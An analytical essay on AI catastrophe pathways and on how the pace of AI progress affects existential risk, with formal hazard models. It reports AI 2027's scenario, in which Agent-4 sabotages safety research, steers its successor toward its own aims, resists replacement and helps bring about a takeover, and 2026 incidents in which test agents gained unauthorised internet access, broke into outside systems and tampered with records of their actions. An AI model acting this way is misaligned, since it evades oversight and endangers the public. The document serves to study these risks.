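In September, the safety team finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise is added to its internal activity, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes of that activity also keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover. The team wants to return to Agent-3 and build a more transparent system, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

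Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims rather than OpenBrain's. Agent-5 is working inside the company by November and advising senior officials by December. Later, the American and Chinese systems make their own deal under cover of a peace agreement, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the alternative ending, the committee votes to slow down, researchers discover what Agent-4 was doing, and OpenBrain replaces it with weaker but more transparent models.

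Speed matters most in the step from the warning to Agent-5. At 50 times the ordinary pace, about four years of algorithmic research takes one month. At the ordinary pace, the safety team would have had those four years to find out whether the warning was real. Speed also affects the vote. A two-month pause would use up OpenBrain's lead at any pace, but few governments would run a serious risk to protect two months of ordinary progress.

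Kokotajlo and colleagues think the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, the eight months from Agent-3 to Agent-5 would take more than three years. They also say the story would be significantly more optimistic if the systems that automate research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, because people could then notice misalignment much more easily. Whether the reasoning is faithful seems to matter at least as much as the pace, since a safety team with clear evidence in September might have won the vote.

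*AI 2027 Response* raises a different objection, that Agent-4 has an alignment problem too. It can't be sure that a more capable successor would share its aims, so it might hold back the research that would replace it. In the scenario, Agent-4 does hold some research back, but then solves the problem by working out in detail how its own mind works. If that proved too hard, misalignment could slow a takeoff. People might not recognise the cause, since they would see only disappointing progress.

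The response also criticises the scenario for leaving out other strong American companies. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) has since explored a version in which two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only one month. Closer rivals would make it harder for one company's AI to dominate, but would also make each company more reluctant to pause.

### Misuse of new destructive abilities

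A system that does what a malicious person asks can cause harm without being misaligned. For example, a model becomes able to guide an amateur in making a biological weapon. Someone then gets access to the model without its safeguards, uses its advice to build a working weapon and releases it before defences are ready.

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that describes the first steps from a capability gain to harm. A week before OpenBrain releases a cheaper model called Agent-3-mini, outside evaluators retrain it on biological data and find it alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a bioweapon. Its safeguards work as long as it runs on OpenBrain's servers, so the main danger is that someone steals the model. If real open models stay four months behind the best closed ones, attackers may not need to steal a model, because they could wait for an open one with the same ability and remove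 its safeguards.

Fast capability gain can lead to harm by shortening the time to prepare between the first clear warning and the dangerous ability. Suppose that, at the first clear warning, medical countermeasures will take 24 months to prepare and the dangerous ability is 30 months of ordinary progress away. At the ordinary pace, the countermeasures are ready six months before the ability arrives. If progress is ten times faster but the weapon and the attacker are the same, the ability arrives after three months, leaving 21 months without protection.

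The order in which abilities arrive could matter as much as the pace. GovAI warns that models with dangerous biological skills might appear before adequate safeguards against misuse. But faster AI research doesn't by itself speed up the later steps of a biological attack. An attacker still has to obtain materials and do careful laboratory work, which gives the authorities chances to intervene that don't depend on AI.

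### Seizure of power by a small group

Solving alignment would remove the danger that *AI 2027* describes, but it could make it easier for the people in charge to seize power, because they would have a powerful system that reliably obeyed them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore lists takeover by people as a separate risk from takeover by AI.

In one plausible sequence, a few executives or officials have exclusive access to the best systems, perhaps in secret. They gain an advantage their opponents can't match by using the systems for cyberattacks or, in GovAI's example, targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. Courts, legislatures and rival companies react too late. Would-be dictators have always depended on soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an order, but the group needs fewer of these people as AI takes over the work of the state.

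Speed matters at the step from exclusive access to an unmatchable advantage. In *AI 2027*, only the immediate team, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, and a few dozen officials are supposed to know the full abilities of Agent-2. At the scenario's pace for August 2027, 25 times the ordinary one, four months of secrecy would hide more than eight years of ordinary progress. Existing checks on power rest on the assumption that nobody can get that far ahead unnoticed.

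Replacing officials and soldiers with AI takes longer, and could weaken the same checks over decades of gradual progress. Faster AI research therefore makes a sudden seizure of power more likely, but a gradual one could still happen if research were slower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and notes that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. A group that already has a decisive advantage has little reason to sign one.

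### Conflict between states that fear falling behind

A state may attack because it expects to be much weaker later. GovAI warns that if a modest lead in military research could become decisive, rivals would have an incentive to take or threaten pre-emptive action.

*AI 2027* describes how such a crisis might develop. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both move forces around Taiwan. By August, China is two months behind, and AI speeds up Chinese research tenfold and American research 25-fold. At those rates, the gap grows by 15 months of ordinary progress every month. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips, while the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres. China later offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president sees no reason to stop while winning.

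The speed of progress affects how quickly the gap between the two states widens. When progress is slow, the state that is behind has time to catch up, copy its rival or negotiate, and the balance of power changes little from one year to the next. But if the gap grows every month, waiting looks dangerous to that state. The leading state may also decide that waiting is dangerous and strengthen its position before its rival acts.

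This scenario also depends the least on what AI can actually do. A government that *believes* an intelligence explosion has begun might attack even if a chip shortage was about to stop it. Confident forecasts of rapid gain could therefore contribute to a war even if the rapid gain never happens. On the other hand, GovAI mentions that no lead lasts long if new capabilities spread quickly between countries, and that advances that favour defence could make the balance more stable.

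### What would hold back a very capable system?

The scenarios assume that more capable AI soon brings more power. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish intelligence from resources, authority and the ability to coordinate many actors. A model that can only produce text, however capable, depends on people or other software to act on that text. Even a mediocre model can do a great deal of damage if it controls a critical service.

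GovAI concedes that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory approval all take time. AI may also become superhuman at a few things, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it is superhuman at everything. That would give society more time to respond.

Physical limits would hold back an AI that needs new factories or an army of robots, but they would do little to stop one that steals files, disables computer networks or gives its owners misleading advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues maintain that their scenario would still work if the AI in it, Agent-5, were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already want to believe that it is safe. Their argument is fairly convincing for the takeover of a company, but less so for the later stages, in which machines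 have to replace the whole human economy.

Physical limits also slow down protection. Factories take time to build, whether they would produce an AI-designed weapon or a vaccine. Where an attack is mostly digital or biological and the defence is mostly industrial, these limits may help the attacker.

### Which links are weakest?

Sienicki and Sienicki split the path to a catastrophe that ends humanity's future into steps. A hazardous process has to begin, affect the outside world, spread widely, outrun attempts to stop it and grow into a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole. The catastrophe must then leave no realistic way to survive or recover. Each step needs its own evidence, because evidence that AI can cause a serious accident doesn't show that no one could contain it.

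The 2026 incidents provide some evidence about the early links. In July, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to GovAI, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

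Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models tried to conceal their actions in these cases.

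These incidents show that AI agents can cross the boundaries of a task, affect outsiders and, in OpenAI's case, organise themselves in a way that nobody intended. A few years ago, those claims rested mostly on theory. The incidents don't show agents with a lasting plan to gain power or agents trying to shape a successor. All of these agents were working on hacking tests, so it is hard to say how often similar behaviour would occur in ordinary work.

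The incidents provide almost no evidence about the effect of speed. Weak isolation and a configuration error would have been just as dangerous if AI had taken ten more years to reach the same level. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of problematic actions by their models, most of which caused no known harm outside the companies. Without a rate for earlier models, that count is also weak evidence about the effect of speed. It would be more useful to know whether a safeguard built after one incident still works on the next generation of models, and whether it fails more often when generations arrive faster.

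The evidence for the middle links is more indirect. Research on electricity and communication networks shows how a failure in one system can spread to others that depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki cite this work but caution that it describes model networks, and that a real cascade would also have to get past backups, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures.

They find the greatest uncertainty in the last steps of the chain, which lead to permanent outcomes, although they don't rank the individual steps or give them probabilities. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so even a disaster that killed billions would not by itself cause extinction. Anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to explain what would happen to the survivors. *AI 2027* explains this with a hostile AI that is still active and controls a robot economy, so the scenario's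 ending depends on every earlier step.

Speed probably matters most at the link where people try to stop the process. Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring how often overseers detect dangerous behaviour while an effective response is still possible, and how often their response then succeeds. It is less clear that speed affects recovery, since survivors don't lose the ability to rebuild just because AI improved quickly before the disaster.

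### Harm without a fast takeoff

AI could also cause permanent harm without a sudden disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people and institutions might hand over one decision after another because AI makes those decisions better or more cheaply. Each step could be reasonable, but over time people might lose the skills and institutions they need to challenge the decisions or take them back. Humanity could end up numerous, healthy and prosperous but have no real influence over its future.

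Sienicki and Sienicki count the loss of influence as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and no realistic way to reverse it remains. Delegation alone doesn't meet this demanding condition, because people delegate constantly and usually keep the power to change their minds. Nobody has shown how a society would reach the point where it could no longer reverse the loss, or how it would know that it had.

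They keep this possibility separate in their accounting. Let C be an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E a permanent loss of humanity's future, and Q the chance of avoiding E if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent, the chance of permanent loss after one is 30 percent, and the chance of permanent loss without any catastrophe is 2 percent. The total chance of permanent loss is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.02, or 5 percent. Halving the chance of catastrophe reduces the total to 3.5 percent rather than 2.5, because the 2 percent chance of gradual loss stays the same. These numbers are illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates.

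On their account, accelerating AI research is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. It could make AI harder to control, but it could also improve the tools for testing and defence. Capability can outgrow control over years of smooth progress, and a system can be badly controlled even if it isn't improving. Slower progress would give institutions more time to notice a gradual loss of influence, but this would help only if they used the time to keep alternatives to AI available and preserve the right to overrule it.

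## How does the speed of progress enter the probability of catastrophe?

Slower progress gives people more time to make AI safe, but it also exposes them to unsafe systems for longer. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the danger comes from the passage of time and how much from progress itself.

### State hazard and step hazard

Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in *Superintelligence*. A *state risk* comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives the example of asteroid strikes. The longer humanity goes without a defence, the more likely it is that a large asteroid hits. A *step risk* comes from a single risky event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. Delaying the event doesn't by itself change how dangerous it is.

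Bostrom, who was considering the long run, judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it, according to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to his book. Gan applies the same distinction within the takeoff. *State hazard* is the danger per month of running a model of a given capability, since a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* is the danger per unit of capability gained, since nobody yet knows the properties of a newly trained, stronger model. Gan compares the takeoff to climbing a mountain, where state hazard is like the cold and thin air, which harm a climber more with each day spent high up, and step hazard is like the chance of a fall on each stretch of the climb.

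### Why slowing down alone raises the risk

Let F be Gan's capability index, which rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff. Let h(F) be the state hazard per month and k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability, both before any safety research. If capability is rising at the rate dF/dt, the hazard rate is

λ = h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt.

To get the cumulative hazard, we add this up over the takeoff. In a short time dt, the step term contributes k(F) · (dF/dt) · dt, which is just k(F) · dF, so time drops out. The state term contributes h(F) · dt, and dt is the number of months per unit of capability, dt/dF, times dF. The total is

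H = ∫₀¹ h(F) · (dt/dF) dF + ∫₀¹ k(F) dF.

The first integral multiplies the state hazard at each capability level by the time spent there. The second does not depend on the pace of progress, because doubling the pace doubles the step hazard in each month but halves the number of months. Slowing down therefore increases the first integral and does not change the second, so without safety research a slower takeoff is more dangerous.

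Suppose the state hazard is 0.02 a month at every capability level, the step hazard adds up to 0.5 over the whole takeoff, and capability rises at an even pace. An 18-month takeoff then has a cumulative hazard of 18 × 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.86, which gives a 58 percent probability of catastrophe. A 36-month takeoff has a cumulative hazard of 36 × 0.02 + 0.5 = 1.22, which gives a 70 percent probability.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, had already used the same change of variable for technology in general. They also show that the second integral is independent of speed only if the step hazard is proportional to the pace, as in Gan's model and in Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of risky inventions. If the step hazard is instead proportional to the pace raised to a power ζ, the danger per unit of capability is proportional to the pace raised to the power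 ζ − 1. A faster pace then lowers the integral if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. The power could be above 1 if, for instance, several untested models interact or one safety team has to watch them all.

With ζ = 2 in the illustration, stretching the takeoff from 18 to 36 months halves the step hazard to 0.25. The total hazard is then 0.97, which gives a 62 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 58 percent at 18 months. Shortening the takeoff to 9 months doubles the step hazard to 1.0 and raises the probability to 69 percent. The probability is lowest for a takeoff of about 21 months, so even if haste is dangerous in itself, slowing down without learning anything lowers the risk only up to a point.

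In Gan's fitted scenario, cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of the laboratory's compute lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research produced nothing, this slowdown would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making the laboratory do its research with a 21-month-old model would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of that delay comes late in the takeoff, when state hazard is highest.

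A pause at the start can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything from it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard while the laboratory waits and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. The pause lowers the risk only because early models are fairly safe to run and because ζ is 1. If the danger rose more than proportionally with the speed of catching up, the reduction could disappear.

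In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. Faster growth can bring safety technology sooner, and it makes society richer and so more willing to pay for safety. But their argument concerns long-run growth across all technologies, and has little bearing on a case where one dangerous technology speeds up while protective ones don't. They also note that favouring some technologies over others may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace.

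### What safety knowledge changes

Gan measures safety knowledge, S, by the protection it gives:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

Adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to S halves both kinds of hazard. If S grows by 0.086 a month, each month of research removes 8.3 percent of the hazard that would otherwise remain. In the illustration, starting from no knowledge, this is enough to reverse the answer:

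| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| State hazard, no learning | 0.360 | 0.720 |
| Step hazard, no learning | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| **Probability, no learning** | **58%** | **70%** |
| State hazard, with learning | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Step hazard, with learning | 0.254 | 0.154 |
| **Probability, with learning** | **35%** | **31%** |

The slower takeoff still has only slightly more state hazard, because most of the extra months come after the laboratory has built up protection. Its step hazard falls by about two-fifths, because researchers know more by the time each advance happens.

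The two schedules are equally dangerous if knowledge cuts hazard by about 4.8 percent a month. Below that rate, the faster takeoff is safer. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a year of alignment research would lower a 50 percent chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point, which is a cut of about 3 percent a *year* in cumulative hazard. At that rate, the 18-month takeoff would have a 57 percent chance of catastrophe and the 36-month one 69 percent. McAleese was guessing about research done mostly by humans, before AI could help much, so the guess doesn't refute the figure of 8.3 percent a month. But the two rates differ by a factor of more than thirty, and which takeoff is safer depends on which rate is closer to the truth.

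For a slower takeoff to be safer, safety knowledge also has to grow with time rather than with capability. If AI does the safety research and that research speeds up in step with everything else, the laboratory will have learned the same amount by each capability level, however long it took to get there. The 36-month takeoff then has no advantage in knowledge but still has the extra state hazard, so its probability of catastrophe is 46 percent, compared with 35 percent for the 18-month takeoff.

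Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple example of the opposite case, in which safety improves over time regardless of technology. The hazard rate at time t is the technology level divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t) raised to a power below 1, the cumulative hazard is finite and civilisation may survive forever. If the power is above 1, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. Speeding up technology enough to move from the first case to the second therefore makes eventual catastrophe certain, because safety doesn't improve fast enough to compensate.

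Real safety research probably lies between these cases. Better AI could greatly speed up some of it, such as running tests or searching a model's internals for signs of deception. Other parts need time, because people have to see how a system behaves in use or agree on what to do about it. A participant in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites a similar argument from Yudkowsky, that work on unsafe general AI is easier to divide among many researchers than work on safe AI, so extra labour and computing power would help the unsafe project more.

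### Gan's four blocks

Gan's full model replaces the constants of the illustration with quantities that change during the takeoff. It has four blocks, and the first is compute and capability. At full speed, the laboratory puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Capability rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK),

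where K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research and φ(F) is how productive a model of capability F is at research. Over 18 months, compute grows eightfold, which makes research √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. The growth of φ makes it another ten times as fast, for a total of 28. As a result, capability creeps up for a year and crosses the upper half of its range in the last three months.

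The block for safety knowledge is

dS/dt = σ · (0.5 + 0.5 · √(s/0.05)),

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research and σ is the monthly gain at the usual 5 percent. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since developers also learn from watching the models they have released. The other half has diminishing returns, so moving *all* compute to safety multiplies the share by 20 but the learning by only 2.7. This makes time valuable, because compute can't easily replace it.

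The same equation includes the strong assumption that safety research at a fixed share of compute does not speed up at all while capability research becomes 28 times as fast. Gan also tests a yield that triples as capability rises, and one that grows with the amount of safety compute. Both are milder than letting AI speed up safety research as much as capability research.

In Gan's hazard block, half of the hazard at every date is state hazard and half is step hazard when progress runs at full speed. Gan assumes that the danger per unit of capability, after the protection a laboratory ordinarily builds up, is nine times as high at the end of the takeoff as at the start. The pace of progress also rises 28-fold, so the monthly hazard rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20, with more of the increase coming from the faster pace than from more dangerous models. If the hazard stayed at its final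 level, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 70 percent.

The last block is customer services, which depend on model quality and on how much compute is left to run the models. Services determine what would be lost in a slower or safer takeoff, but they don't affect the danger.

### Where the 75 and 40 percent come from

Two judgments determine the size of the danger and the productivity of safety research. The first is that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The second is that a safety regime could reduce that chance to 40 percent, a cumulative hazard of 0.511.

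To use the second figure, Gan represents the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. Compute stops growing during the pause, safety research keeps its usual 5 percent share, and the laboratory then resumes its old path. Gan solves for the σ that gives 40 percent and gets 0.086 a month, which is the source of the 8.3 percent a month. At that value, a year of research multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. Running the first model for the extra year adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to the 40 percent.

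Both percentages come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The project says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and how hard alignment is, and it offers the figures "for the sake of example". The 1.5-year takeoff comes from the same example, in which outside assessors estimate the risks of three leading companies. The figures illustrate how a regulator might turn an overall risk into a monthly limit, and no data or calculation supports them.

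The monthly limit of roughly 1 percent per company comes from the same example. Three companies at 1 percent a month for 18 months have a cumulative hazard of 0.54, which gives a probability of 42 percent, close to the 40 percent. Over 30 months, the length of the takeoff after a year's delay, the same rate would give 59 percent. The example's numbers therefore fit a regime that makes each month safer without making the takeoff much longer.

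That differs from the pause in Gan's model. The AI Futures Project expects the regime to work partly by getting companies to choose safer but costlier designs, pay for more monitoring and withdraw a model caught misbehaving. It would also prefer to slow down late in the takeoff, when more capable AI can help with alignment. Gan calls the pause a modelling assumption. In the model, the whole fall from 75 to 40 percent comes from knowledge gained by waiting. If better designs and monitoring would achieve part of that fall, a month of research is worth less than 8.3 percent.

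The fitted value is also sensitive to the 40 percent figure. If the regime brought the risk down only to 60 percent, the same equation would give a cut of about 3.6 percent a month. That is below the break-even rate in the 18-versus-36-month illustration, so the faster takeoff would be safer.

### Which results are new information?

Gan fitted the model to both percentages, so neither is evidence for the other. Quoting them as the model's findings would count the AI Futures Project's example twice.

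Another prominent result is that three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months, but this is partly an assumption. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range, and the growth equation determines that the laboratory crosses this half in about three months. The exact share is Gan's choice, though danger plausibly does come late, and the AI Futures Project also suggests that the early stages may be less risky.

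The 75 percent is the risk that remains after the safety research a laboratory does anyway. If that research is as productive as the fit implies, it greatly reduces the risk. With the same hazards and no safety knowledge at all, a full-speed takeoff would have a 99.6 percent chance of catastrophe. Anyone who accepts both of the example's percentages, and Gan's reading of the second, must also accept this figure, though many people who find 75 percent plausible might hesitate to do so.

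Other results are new but depend on values that nobody has measured. In the model, the risk is 15 percent if the laboratory pauses for the first 12 months, moves its research compute into safety during the pause, and then follows its old path a year late. The risk is 15 percent rather than 40 percent because of the square-root rule for safety compute, whose values Gan labels illustrative.

Gan also reruns the model with a takeoff of 36 months, refitting the hazards so that the risk is still 75 percent. The rerun tests whether the policy comparisons hold for a different takeoff length, and nearly all of them do. It can't show whether a slower takeoff is safer, because the refitting removes any difference in risk.

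What follows from the structure alone is more durable. Slower research without learning raises the risk for any positive state hazard, as long as step hazard is proportional to the pace. And if every hazard in the model shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of two paths stays the same, because the factor multiplies both totals. Gan illustrates this by rerunning the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent, since other forecasters and surveys give lower figures than 75. The reruns assume that the early pause cuts cumulative hazard by the same proportion each time, which gives these probabilities:

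| Probability at full speed | Cumulative hazard at full speed | Probability after the early pause |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.386 | 40% |
| 25% | 0.288 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 3.8% |
| 5% | 0.051 | 1.9% |

Gan's main results about combining a risk ceiling with a deadline are the same in all four cases, provided the ceiling shrinks along with the hazard. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds the same pattern for a policy that moves compute from customers to safety early in the takeoff. The policy lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent in one case and from 25 to 14 percent in another, and it cuts cumulative hazard by just under half in both.

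People who disagree about the overall risk can therefore agree about which of two schedules is safer. They may still disagree about whether the safer one is worth adopting, since the early pause lowers a 75 percent risk by 35 percentage points but a 5 percent risk by only about 3. The reruns vary the size of the danger, but not how fast knowledge grows or how long it stays useful. Uncertainty about those two factors is more important because they determine the effect of slowing down.

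### Does safety knowledge carry over to stronger models?

In Gan's main scenario, a method that halves the danger of today's model also halves the danger of every later one. That may be true of a general method for reading a model's goals, but it is less likely to be true of a monitor that depends on the model reasoning in plain English, since later models might not.

Gan also lets knowledge fade as capability advances:

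dS/dt = (new learning) − d · S · dF/dt.

If d is 0.69, half of the knowledge a laboratory has at the start of the takeoff is still useful at the end. The 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety then lowers the risk by 44 percentage points instead of 60.

Under the same rule, fading knowledge weakens the case for a slower takeoff in the 18-versus-36-month illustration and, if the fading is severe, removes it. If half of the knowledge lasts from start to finish, the probability of catastrophe is about 38 percent for the 18-month takeoff and 35 percent for the 36-month one, so the slower takeoff is still slightly safer. If only a tenth lasts, both probabilities are about 44 percent.

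This calculation assumes that knowledge goes out of date only as capability grows, so a laboratory loses none of it by waiting. Methods could also go out of date for other reasons, for example if attackers learn to get round them. The extra months would then be less useful than in this calculation.

### Does the danger end when the takeoff ends?

Gan's total, like the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, leaves out any hazard after the last milestone, on the grounds that top-expert-dominating AI could help align its successors if it is still under control. McAleese goes further and assumes that once superintelligent AI exists, either a catastrophe has already happened or an aligned system is powerful enough to prevent all other catastrophes.

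The main scenario's results depend heavily on the assumption that the state hazard drops from its highest level to zero on the day the last milestone arrives. At the end of a full-speed takeoff, this hazard is 0.60 a month even after allowing for safety knowledge. If it instead fell from there by 8.3 percent a month, it would add about 6.9 to the cumulative hazard. Together with the 1.386 from the takeoff, that would leave a chance of survival of about 1 in 4,000.

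Gan also tests versions in which the danger continues after the takeoff, but scales down all the hazards so that the total risk at full speed is still 75 percent. If the state hazard continues in full, more than four-fifths of the danger comes after the takeoff. This changes the value of different policies considerably. Requiring laboratories to do research with older models lowers the risk by 30 percentage points in that version, compared with 7 in the main scenario, because knowledge gained near the end of the takeoff also protects the long period that follows.

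*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world in which advanced AI does nothing to reduce existential risk. In one version, the hazard rate rises with consumption towards an upper limit and never falls, so cumulative hazard grows without bound. Even a limit of 0.1 percent a year would give a 10 percent chance of extinction after about a century and a 63 percent chance after a thousand years. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough for cumulative hazard to stay finite. Otherwise, a catastrophe is eventually certain, and the length of the takeoff can change only when it happens.

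Gan's least realistic assumption seems to be that the danger ends suddenly. This would be reasonable if the first top-expert-dominating AI were well aligned, its developers used it mainly for safety, and nobody else built a less safe rival. If any of these conditions failed, a model of the takeoff alone would leave out some of the danger, possibly most of it.

### Does hazard rise smoothly?

In Gan's scenario, each small gain in capability is slightly more dangerous than the last. The danger could instead come mostly from one advance, such as the first model able to copy itself out of a laboratory. Suppose that the whole step hazard of 0.5 in the illustration came at a single moment, with knowledge again cutting hazard by 8.3 percent a month. If that moment is at the end of the takeoff, the risk is 25 percent for an 18-month takeoff and 22 percent for a 36-month one. If it is at the beginning,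 before anyone has learned anything, the risks are 49 and 51 percent, so the faster takeoff is slightly safer. In this example, when the dangerous advance comes matters far more than the pace of the takeoff, and someone who measured only the mild hazards of earlier models could not tell when it would come.

The hazard in Gan's equations also depends only on current capability, pace and knowledge, so AI-driven cyberattacks and political crises in one year don't make the next year more dangerous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a different route to catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society, making it more likely that a later shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

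The effect of speed depends on whether society can recover from the damage. Suppose a takeoff causes eight evenly spaced disruptions, and society needs six months to recover from each. In an 18-month takeoff, a disruption arrives every two and a quarter months, so society is recovering from as many as three at once. In a 36-month takeoff, one arrives every four and a half months, and the overlap never exceeds two. Slower progress then protects people even if they learn nothing about AI safety in the meantime. This is the case where ζ is above 1. But if the damage is permanent, such as a lasting loss of trust in elections, all eight disruptions accumulate at either speed, and the slower takeoff only leaves a weakened society exposed for longer.

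## When do the models favour delay?

Delay is worthwhile as long as safety improves faster than other dangers build up. Damon Binder formalised this condition in 2021, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises it. Binder weighs a step risk against a state risk. The step risk is the risk of launching a superintelligent system, which shrinks as safety research advances. The state risk is the background hazard from everything else, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which lasts until a successful launch removes it. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard.

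Suppose that launching today would fail with a probability of 50 percent, that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and that the background hazard, the chance that humanity is destroyed while it waits, is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting one year raises safety, meaning the chance that the launch goes well, from 50 to 55 percent. This relative gain of 10 percent far outweighs the hazard, and waiting remains worthwhile for decades. After about 38 years, the risk of launching is just under 1 percent, and waiting is no longer worthwhile because another year would improve the chance of success by only about 0.1 percent, roughly the same as the hazard.

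With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the same reasoning gives a wait of 17 years and a launch at 9 percent risk. If there were no background hazard, launching would never be worthwhile, because waiting a little longer would always make the launch safer without adding any other risk. Much of the disagreement between later models is over which risks to include in the background hazard.

### Counting deaths from old age

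Bostrom includes ordinary death. He asks what would be best for people alive today, nearly all of whom will die within decades if nothing changes, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if

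(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97 percent.

This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't mean that Bostrom would accept a 97 percent risk when waiting could lower it. He uses his next model to work out how long to wait.

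In that model, people die at a constant rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk of launching falls at a constant rate r. These assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

For a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula reproduces the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

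| Share of the risk that a year of safety work removes | Risk at which to launch | Wait, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months |

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing risk both favour an early launch. If a year of work removes 1 percent of a 50 percent risk, waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch by half a percentage point. But each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch that would have succeeded half the time. This reduces their chance of benefiting by about 1.25 points, so waiting isn't worth it. If a year of work removes 10 percent of the risk, the gain is 5 points, and waiting is better until the risk has fallen to 19 percent. If a year removes 99 percent, waiting is extremely valuable, but almost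 all of the benefit arrives within the first year.

The results are most sensitive to other assumptions when safety research progresses slowly. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year lengthens the wait in the first row from zero to 29 years, but in the second row only from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the first row returns to an immediate launch. The model therefore gives almost no guidance to someone who expects safety research to achieve little unless they first decide how much to value distant years of life.

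### Should a pause come early or late?

Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. Before human-level general AI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the real system, run it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a burst of safety progress, followed by diminishing returns.

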